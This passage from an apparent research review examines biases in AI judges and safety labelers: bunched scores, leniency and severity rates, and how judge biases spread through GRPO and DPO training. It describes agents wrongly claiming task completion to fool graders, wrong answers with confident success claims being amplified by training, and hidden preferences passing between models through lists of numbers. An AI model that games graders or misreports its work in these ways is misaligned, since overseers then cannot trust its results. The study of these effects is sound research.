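| Mistral | 0.71 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
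| Llama | 0.56 | −1.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | −0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

(Sato and colleagues give two different values for Qwen's kurtosis on English–German.)

Post-training usually made these models better judges of translation, even where it made their scores more bunched together. Across the seven language pairs, correlation with human scores rose in 24 of 28 comparisons, and all four declines were Gemma's. Llama became a much better judge of Romanian–English translations, while Gemma became almost useless as a judge of English–German ones. Kurtosis, which measures the bunching, rose in only 15 of the 28 translation comparisons but in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction.

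Sato and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and agreement with human scores, and suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. That seems risky because a judge that gave half its translations a 7 and half an 8 would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, although it used only two of the ten scores. The dataset may also affect both measures. If most of its translations are about equally good, a judge's scores will bunch together and correlate weakly with human scores, even if it judges well.

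The model's default score was more common for some texts than for others. In English–German translation, all the models except Gemma gave it more often to fluent, predictable sentences, and in English grammar correction, all four gave it more often when the correction had changed more words. Scores also bunched less for translations from Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest that these languages are rarer in the post-training data, but they couldn't check because the developers haven't fully disclosed it.

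The study compared only base models and finished assistants, so supervised fine-tuning could be responsible for all of the bunching in scores. Part of the change may be an improvement, since Sato and colleagues suspect that the base models' scores were spread out partly because those models followed the instructions poorly and answered at random.

### Three attempts to spread the scores

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on English–German translation and English grammar correction. The simplest, raising the temperature, reduced the bunching but seldom improved the judgments. They tried four temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3, and agreement with human scores was best at 1.0 for Gemma and at the original 0.7 for the other models.

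The second remedy gave more weight to scores that the model used too rarely. For each score y, the team estimated p(y), how often the model gave it overall, and q(y), how often people did. They then weighted each of the ten samples in proportion to q(y)/p(y), instead of taking a plain average. On English–German this reduced the kurtosis of all four models, from 52.9 to 3.4 in Mistral's case, but Mistral's correlation with human scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15. If all ten samples are 8, the weighted average is still 8, so the method can't separate translations that always get the same score.

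The third was to change the scale in the prompt to 1–5 or 1–100. The best choice depended a lot on the model, as the results for grammar correction show.

| Correlation with human scores, English grammar | Base, 0–9 | Post-trained, 0–9 | Reweighted, 0–9 | Post-trained, 1–5 | Post-trained, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
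| Llama | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Sato and colleagues consider changing the scale the most promising of the three, and on this task the 1–5 scale helped three of the four models. The improvement did not always come from less bunching. Mistral's scores bunched more on the 1–100 scale, with kurtosis rising from 8.5 to 12.1, yet their correlation with human scores improved as much as on the 1–5 scale. For Gemma on English–German, the 1–100 scale raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, still less than half of the base model's 0.33. The best scale differed between models and tasks, so finding it requires items that people have already scored.

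## Do the graders and labelers in use err towards leniency or towards severity?

Models that judge quality or task success mostly err towards leniency, accepting too much bad work. Models that label harmful content err in both directions, depending on the model, the task and sometimes which letter stands for which answer. The evidence comes from audits that check finished models against gold labels. The models in an audit usually differ in their pretraining, data and every stage of post-training, so the audits show which way each model errs but can't prove that preference fine-tuning caused it.

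A lenient judge accepts what it should reject, but the sign of c depends on what "yes" means. Leniency is a positive c for a labeler looking for hate speech, where "yes" means a violation, and a negative c for a grader checking answers, where "yes" means correct.

### Three models label tweets

Kotte (*Two Wrongs, No Right*, 2026) tested three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on six tasks from TweetEval, a public collection of labeled tweets. The tasks were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte reports error rates for the first two, from which d′ and c can be calculated with the standard formulas.

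| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate speech** | | | | |
| Zephyr | 0.684 | 0.239 | 1.19 | +0.12 |
| Mistral | 0.949 | 0.604 | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.935 | 0.533 | 1.43 | −0.80 |
| **Offensive language** | | | | |
| Zephyr | 0.271 | 0.031 | 1.26 | +1.24 |
| Mistral | 0.688 | 0.165 | 1.46 | +0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.737 | 0.181 | 1.55 | +0.14 |

On hate speech, the models separate hateful tweets from others about equally well and differ mainly in threshold. With 215 hateful tweets and 285 others, chance could explain the differences in separation (d′), but not a gap of about 1 in threshold (c). At Zephyr's threshold, Mistral would catch about 72% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flag 21% of the others, slightly better than Zephyr on both counts. At its own threshold, Mistral wrongly flags 60% of the others.

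Zephyr nevertheless had the best macro-F1 (a common summary of performance across classes) on hate speech, with 0.722 against 0.662 for Qwen and 0.622 for Mistral. Its threshold suited these tweets better. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that comparing two judges at their default thresholds means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. The judge that looks better may be worse at every matching threshold.

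The formula used for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If the curve for hateful tweets is wider, as the curve for correct answers was in Cacioli's study, the formula understates Mistral's and Qwen's ability to tell hateful tweets from others, relative to Zephyr's.

The direction of error also changed with the task. Mistral and Qwen were severe on hate speech but slightly lenient on offensive language. Zephyr was close to neutral on hate speech but missed 73% of offensive tweets. Kotte suggests that the models give socially desirable answers. One model might avoid applying a negative label, while another might apply it too often to avoid seeming permissive. This explanation is hard to test with these results because it fits errors in both directions.

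Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets contained hate speech, but only by luck, because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. If 10% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have produced an uncorrected estimate of 28%.

The models labeled 280 tweets about abortion as "against", "favor" or "none". The gold labels put 67.5% of the tweets against abortion, but Zephyr labeled only 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9% each. All three used "none" too often. This may reflect caution about a political topic, but a model that can't work out what a tweet implies would also naturally answer "none". The test covers one topic on one platform, so it doesn't show that the models generally drift towards neutral labels.

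Kotte also tried three other prompts. One stressed safety and fairness, another told the model it was a text-classification function, and the last asked it to reason briefly. None fixed the errors in all three models. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's share of "against" labels from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the true share, while the reasoning prompt raised it to 53.9%. Reasoning also reduced the share of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed from 31.6% to 20.2%. Zephyr's overall share of "hate speech" labels implies a false-alarm rate of about 22%, so its d′ rose to about 1.6, which means it more accurately distinguished hateful tweets from others, beyond any change in its threshold. For Mistral and Qwen, though, reasoning slightly increased the share of hateful tweets missed.

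### Moderation with "A" and "B"

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The models had to answer "A" to flag the content or "B" not to flag it.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.923 | 0.848 | 0.40 | −1.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.898 | 0.403 | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.925 | 0.272 | 2.05 | −0.42 |
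| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.913 | 0.186 | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.739 | 0.151 | 1.67 | +0.20 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.459 | 0.098 | 1.19 | +0.70 |

(The rates cover seven quite different benchmarks, so d′ and c are rough summaries.)

Llama flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful content. Unlike Kotte's models, these also differ a lot in sensitivity. Changing Llama's threshold would help little, because Llama barely separates harmful from harmless content in this format.

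The answer format mattered a great deal. When Hu swapped the two letters for four models on three of the benchmarks, the direction of error reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Its c went from +1.36 to −1.33, so most of its apparent leniency on that benchmark was a preference for answering "B". Gemma moved in the opposite direction on the same items. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters reversed the direction of error in only one of the 12 combinations.

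Llama still flagged too much after the swap, but it became better at telling the cases apart. On WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, its d′ rose from 0.34 to 1.53. A constant preference for "A" should have moved only Llama's threshold, c, so the order of the letters must have affected something else too.

All six models were overconfident. For each one, Hu fitted a single temperature on half the items and tested it on the other half, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, which lowers a stated confidence of 99% to about 62%. The rescaling changed no labels, so Llama still flagged 85% of harmless content even though its ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118.

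Hu's tests include one comparison within a model family, between Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1-Distill-Llama wrongly flagged 16.5% of harmless content and missed 20.8% of harmful content, which gives a d′ of 1.79 and a c of +0.08. Its threshold was very different from Llama's, and its sensitivity was much better. The different post-training may not explain all of the difference, because R1-Distill-Llama also reasoned before it answered and Llama did not.

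Models built for moderation flagged less readily than general models. On the six benchmarks that fit their purpose, four such models had false-alarm rates of 4–19%, against an average of 33% for the general models. But two of the four missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 let through 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma 50.2%. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, so some of its misses come from a narrower definition of "harmful" rather than a higher threshold for flagging.

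### How newer models compare with people

Larger and newer models flag hate speech more readily than most people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on comments that more than 200 people each had rated. Every rater answered ten questions per comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a Rasch model, which separates a rater's threshold from the content of the comment:

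log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the rater picks answer k, where higher answers mean more hateful. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high answer to that question, τₖ is the added difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k, and α is the rater's threshold. All nine models had a lower α than the median person, so they gave more hateful answers more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52).

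The difference between the models and people also varies by question, so one threshold per model doesn't fully capture it. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the scale to the models' ratings alone, the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further from the milder ones than they were on the human scale. To go from calling a comment disrespectful to saying that it called for violence, the models needed much more additional evidence than people did.

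Instructions can also shift a labeler's threshold substantially. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching from a strict to a lenient rubric changed between 32% and 70.5% of four judges' verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. An audit with a single rubric therefore measures the model and the rubric together.

### Judges of quality accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models each wrote line-by-line feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid, after listing the student's mistakes and comparing the program with a corrected version. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

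Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. The bias is easy to miss because invalid feedback is rare. A judge with exactly those rates would be right 90.7% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything.

Such a judge also understates differences between the models it grades. The experts rated 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback as valid, compared with 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge with the rates described earlier would estimate these shares at 93.2% and 95.0%, shrinking the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9.

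Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, and Jain and colleagues describe it as a struggling judge. It distinguished valid from invalid feedback about as well as a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback (d′ is about 1.07 for both), but it was less lenient (c is −0.45, compared with −1.21).

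The study didn't test whether the judges accepted invalid feedback out of a wish to please, as the word "agreeableness" suggests. They may have failed to spot errors that take careful reasoning about code. The prompt warned that the feedback might be invalid, but it also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have made it more credible. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of it, and a rule that let any four judges veto an item rejected 30.9%.

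Errors in gold labels can make a judge look lenient when it isn't. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided this by building 210 short science answers from known parts. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and each answer contained a random subset of them. A sentence on the same topic that said something else often replaced a missing point. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards leniency, crediting 10.4% of the missing points and overlooking only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewording those lines might help more than a stricter threshold everywhere.

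### Did the agent finish the task?

Computer-using agents operate websites and programs on a person's behalf, and developers increasingly use other models to decide whether the agents succeeded. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs by these agents on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu for *OSReward*. Three people labeled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers then gave 27 models the last five screenshots from each run and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and asked whether the agent had completed the task.

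Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one among the strongest judges. Part of the excess arises because 57% of the runs were failures. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the overall ratio would be a little over two to one. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, erred towards severity.

Sun and colleagues also separated out 284 hard runs, most of which the human labelers had disagreed on. The acceptance rates on these runs give the following values for five of the judges.

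| | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | d′ | c | d′, hard runs | c, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 2.57 | −0.06 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 2.81 | −0.55 | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 2.01 | +0.13 | 0.32 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 2.35 | −0.68 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 2.79 | −1.49 | 0.09 | −2.21 |

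Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Opus 4.8, but its d′ was no lower, so a stricter threshold might close the gap. Qwen3-VL-30B, by contrast, accepted nearly everything on the hard runs, and its verdicts barely distinguished successes from failures. Its high d′ on the full set is unreliable because it depends on a single rejected success among 440.

Much of this leniency probably arises because the judges rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. Many of the hard failures end with a message from the agent that it has finished. A judge that accepts this message as true will be lenient towards those runs even if it has no general bias towards verdicts of success.

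### The same judge can be lenient on one test and harsh on another

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded themselves and one another on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 general questions scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval has 50 simulated mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, with an average score about 0.8 above the panel's. On MindEval its average was about 0.2 below the panel's, and Zhu and colleagues count it among the harshest judges. It did not score every model low there, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.72 and Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 1.69. Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on both benchmarks.

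The choice of judge can decide which model comes first. When one randomly chosen judge made all five calls per question on MT-Bench, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls by having the five judges take turns. Taking turns cancels each judge's average deviation from the panel, but not any leniency that all five share.

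Essay graders differ even more. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation doesn't measure this gap, because it stays the same if a judge adds 200 points to every score. On English essays, the spread between models was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

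Strictness also changed between versions of the same product. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and found a shift in every pair, by as much as 133 points. A school that switched versions mid-year could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing.

### Reacting too strongly, or to the wrong things

A judge's scores can differ from people's because it reacts too strongly or too weakly, or because it reacts to different things. Chun (2026) calls the first a calibration gap and the second an orientation gap in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, an ICML workshop poster. "Calibration" here means the strength of a reaction, not the accuracy of stated probabilities. In the study, 40 models rated 3,032 social media comments about 50 social groups on a scale from strongly harmful to strongly supportive.

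For each group, Chun estimated how strongly each of six moral dimensions, such as fairness and purity, predicted people's ratings. This gives a list of six numbers, R, and the same calculation for a judge gives another list, C. Two measures compare them:

orientation = ½ × (1 + cos θ)

calibration error = √(Σ(Cₖ − Rₖ)² / 6)

θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. Orientation is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. An orientation gap means poor orientation with a low calibration error. Of the 13 judges that looked well aligned on their median group, 12 had an orientation gap for at least one group.

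That result is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the gaps may be noise. Each judge had up to 50 chances to show a gap. The two measures also aren't independent, because arrows that point in different directions can have a small calibration error only if both are short. When both are short, the six dimensions hardly predict anyone's ratings in that group, and the arrows' directions are hard to estimate.

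Chun suggests that models learn moral concepts in pretraining and the strength of their reactions in preference fine-tuning, which would explain why a model can get one right and the other wrong. The study did not compare training stages, so this remains a hypothesis. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, since rescaling a judge's scores can correct an overreaction but can't make it score on fairness instead of purity.

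*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) looked for the same problem more directly by collecting reasons as well as verdicts. People and models judged 500 moral scenarios, and their verdicts often agreed. But even when a model's verdict matched that of most people, the model tended to give different reasons, putting more or less weight than people did on considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so this evidence is also indirect.

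## What does a biased judge do to the model trained on its verdicts?

A model trained on AI feedback learns from the differences between a judge's scores for answers to the same prompt. A bias in the judge therefore affects the trained model only if it changes those differences. Equal leniency toward all the answers has no effect, but a slight preference for long ones can make nearly every reply longer.

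### A constant cancels

If a judge adds half a point to every score, the same answer still wins when it compares two. A reward model trained on such comparisons can't learn the extra half point, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

The constant also cancels in GRPO. The judge scores each answer in a group written for the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

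Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding half a point to every score raises the mean by half a point and doesn't change the standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same. This holds even if the added amount differs between prompts. A judge that is harsh on essays and lenient on code therefore gives the same training signal as a neutral one, provided it shifts the scores of all answers to a given prompt by the same amount.

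This stops working at the ends of the scale. If a lenient judge gives a 10 to answers that deserve a 9 as well as those that deserve a 10, training rewards them equally. It also fails when developers fine-tune on every answer above a fixed score, because leniency then changes which answers they keep. And if a judge gives all eight answers in a group the same score, which is likely given the bunched scores described earlier, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

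### A moved pass mark does not

Many judges only pass or fail an answer. *When Right Meets Wrong* and other work on GRPO simplify the advantage for this case. If a share p of the group passes, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a fail = −√(p/(1 − p))

Take eight attempts of different quality and two judges that rank them identically. The strict judge passes two and the lenient judge passes seven.

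| Advantage | Two of eight pass | Seven of eight pass |
|---|---|---|
| Best two attempts | +1.73 | +0.38 |
| Third to seventh | −0.58 | +0.38 |
| Worst attempt | −0.58 | −2.65 |

(Some versions of GRPO use the sample standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) notes, which makes all these values about 6% smaller.)

The strict judge mainly trains the model to imitate its two best attempts, while the lenient one mainly trains it to avoid its worst and gives a mediocre attempt the same reward as the best. The judges have the same sensitivity, but for five of the eight attempts, one judge's verdict makes the model more likely to repeat the attempt and the other's makes it less likely.

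If answers are simply right or wrong, a moved pass mark does less harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

J / √(q(1 − q)), where J = hit rate − false-alarm rate

and q is the share of all attempts that pass. As long as J is above zero, training favors right answers. Judges A and B from the forum example both have a J of 0.62, so the formula can compare them as graders, with "yes" now meaning that an answer is right.

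| Advantage gap between right and wrong answers | Perfect judge | Judge A (lenient) | Judge B (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of attempts are right | 2.50 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 50% are right | 2.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 80% are right | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.26 |

The strict judge gives the stronger signal on hard problems and the lenient judge on easy ones. This may be why passing wrong answers reduced accuracy more than failing right ones in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026). A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% accuracy on six benchmarks. Its average was 47.8% when 10% of right answers were marked wrong, and 46.8% when 10% of wrong answers were marked right. The formula predicts this difference if most attempts at the training problems were wrong.

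Rad and colleagues go further and argue that errors of this kind change only how fast a model learns, not where it ends up. By their rule of thumb, a model trained by a judge with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as one trained by a perfect judge. The judges of programming feedback that accepted 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones have a J of 0.21, so a model trained on their verdicts would need nearly five times as many. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards for Python programs, Qwen2.5-3B improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. J is negative exactly when d′ is, as it was for several of Laubrock's post-trained models when they judged authorship.

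The argument assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If some kinds pass more often than others, J can be positive before training and negative by the end. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 99% of wrong answers that end with a confident claim of success. If a tenth of the wrong answers make that claim, J is 0.76. Training makes these answers more common because they have the highest pass rate, and once all the wrong answers make the claim, J is −0.04.

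Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that the pattern of a judge's errors mattered a great deal. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using unit test results corrupted in different ways as the reward, and then measured its performance with the correct tests.

| Reward during training | Best score on new problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
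| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| Results reversed for whole groups of answers, 10% of the time | 0.891 |
| Results reversed for single answers, 10% of the time | 0.864 |
| Verdicts of a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 |
| Verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 |

Reversing the results of a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens at random to 10% of groups, the average signal keeps its direction and 80% of its strength, because the other 90% outweigh the reversed groups. Even at 20%, the trained model did worse by no more than about one percentage point, although the uncertainty allows for nearly three. The small model's verdicts were far more harmful than the random errors. However, that comparison uses only one run per judge, and the two judges differ both in how often they err and in which answers they get wrong, so Plesner and colleagues can't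 tell which difference caused the harm.

### A slight lean toward one feature

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge's reward as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the answer:

R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x)

If δ is larger for long answers, neither pairwise comparison nor standardization removes it. Training cannot separate δ from R* and increases both.

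A weak bias in the labels can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, only one of which has bullet points, and prefers the one with bullet points 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The log-odds formula from earlier divides that gap by β. If half the model's answers had bullet points before training, then at β = 1 the optimal model uses them in 60% of its answers, the same rate as in the labels. At β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 4.05 and the share reaches 98%. If only 10% of answers had bullet points at first, the same β would raise the share to 86.5%. These figures are not forecasts, because they assume perfect optimization.

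Developers can also amplify a judge's bias by recording only the winner of each comparison. A judge may give the answer with bullet points a 60% probability of being better whenever only one of the two answers has them. If the label keeps that probability, the reward gap between the answers is 0.405. If the label keeps only the winner, the answer with bullet points wins every time, and the reward model can keep widening the gap for as long as training lasts.

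GRPO can amplify a small bonus in another way. If four of eight answers have bullet points and score 8.1 while the other four score 8.0, the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same with scores of 10 and 2. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds the same for questions with two possible answers, where the result depends on which answer scores higher and not on by how much. The effect on the log-odds can be large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives that, with pass/fail rewards, each fully optimized round of GRPO sets the log-odds of a pass to

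log-odds under the reference model + 1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))

where p is the pass rate before the round. Bullet points that alone decide the score work like a pass. With p at 0.5 and β at 0.1, they gain 20 in log-odds, whereas a bonus of 0.1 without standardization would add 1. The bonus matters much less when the answers also differ in quality. If the group's scores already vary by a full point, 0.1 is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A judge's small biases therefore do most harm where it can't otherwise tell the answers apart.

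Among judges' biases, the preference for longer answers has the most evidence. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's choices with people's in the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they preferred the longer answer and often disagreed when they preferred the shorter one. People also tended to favor longer answers, so using human labels would have weakened this bias but not removed it.

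In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that the length of a trained model's answers depended heavily on the judge. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions five times, with the same scoring criteria but a different judge each time. About 4% of the untrained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. That share rose to 16% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Under that limit, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b also scored worse than the untrained model, 0.208 against 0.266, probably in part because the limit cut off nearly all its answers.

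A judge that prefers short answers can make the model's answers shorter. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used DPO to make a small Chinese model's essays sound less like AI writing, with GLM-5.3-Flash choosing the better of two drafts. The judge chose the shorter draft in 68% of the pairs. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, and training on 240 pairs cut the median essay from 237 characters to 75. When Qian used only pairs that differed by at most 30 characters in length, the median still fell to 121. Qian suggests that the essays shrank because the casual style the judge liked also tends to be brief.

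### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Besides length, which people can see, a judge may favor features that nobody would notice. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's liking for an animal could pass to another model through labels on lists of numbers.

Magistrali and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations of a number sequence for each prompt and used a second copy of the model as the judge. They calculated how probable each continuation was for the judge with and without an instruction to love a particular animal, such as lions. The continuation whose probability rose most with the instruction became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. After training the first copy on these pairs, they asked it to pick its favorite of five animals. To isolate the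 effect of the labels, they trained another model on the same pairs with the labels swapped and compared the two models' preference for the animal in the judge's instruction.

| Difference between normal and swapped labels (the study's units) | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
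| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

DPO passed on the preference for cats and lions much more strongly than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred lists did, though it also trained on up to three times as many examples. For the second round, the trained models wrote new lists and the judge labeled them. The effect grew only with SFT, and with DPO it shrank for all three animals, though Magistrali and colleagues emphasize the growth.

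This way of choosing pairs is far from ordinary grading because it subtracts the judge's normal probabilities, which removes nearly everything except the effect of the instruction. No developer would do that by accident. When the team instead had the judge pick the list it preferred, the instruction alone did not pass on the preference. For all three animals, the model trained on the normal labels usually showed a weaker preference for the animal than the model trained on swapped labels. A judge that had been trained to favor the animal passed on a preference for lions but not for cats.

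In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used standard GRPO with groups of eight. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the reward for each list was the probability that a judge assigned to it. The judge was the same base model as the student (the model in training), but an instruction or fine-tuning had given it a preference for one animal. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, so that comparing the two would cancel out the effects of anything all judges have in common.

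Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, but excluded two because too many of the lists broke the rules. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved toward the judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The effects were small, with a typical one changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07. The animals the student named when it answered freely hardly changed.

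To explain why the preference got through in some cases only, Kim and Choi approximate one training step as

change in preference ≈ η × Σ A(c) × k(c)

The sum runs over the lists c that the student wrote, η is the learning rate, A(c) is the advantage of a list, and k(c) measures how closely making that list more likely goes together with preferring the judge's animal. For the preference to reach the student's answers, four things have to happen:

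1. The judge's preference must affect its scores, which Kim and Choi call emission. It nearly always did. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal went with a liking for larger or smaller numbers.
2. The lists the judge favors must be ones with a high k, so that learning them moves the student toward the animal (absorption).
3. The small pushes must add up over 80 training steps, while the student's lists keep changing (transfer).
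4. The change must reach the exact words the student would use in an answer (behavior). A shift in the probability of "sloth" within a fixed sentence might not affect a reply that begins with "Sloth".

A direct test supports this account. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi replaced each judge's score with the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The student changed as much as before overall, but the animal preference no longer transferred.

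Most failures with other judges came at the second step. When the judge belonged to the other model family or had 8 billion parameters, its scores still showed its preference, but it favored different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. This is somewhat reassuring for developers whose judge is unrelated to the model in training, but worrying for those whose model scores its own answers.

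Kim and Choi also used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, the student's preferences had shifted reliably in 6 of 12 combinations, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The estimated change in the student's choices was at most one percentage point. An ordinary judge that writes a score from 1 to 10 would probably pass on less of its preference, because a probability carries much finer distinctions than a written score.

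### Classifiers trained on a model's labels

A classifier learns from the labels themselves, not from differences between answers, so a labeler's threshold doesn't cancel out. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Some learned from human labels and others from labels by GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. All the labelers answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

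GPT-5.2 called 21.8% of the comments hostile, close to the 21.7% in the human reference labels, while Qwen3.5 called 30.6% hostile. The classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels also erred more toward flagging. They wrongly flagged 3.2 comments for every hostile one they missed, compared with 2.1 for classifiers trained on human labels and 2.2 for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

Training on a model's labels also made the classifiers more confident in their mistakes. With human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90, depending on the classifier. The share was 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that reviews only the uncertain cases would therefore catch fewer of the errors.

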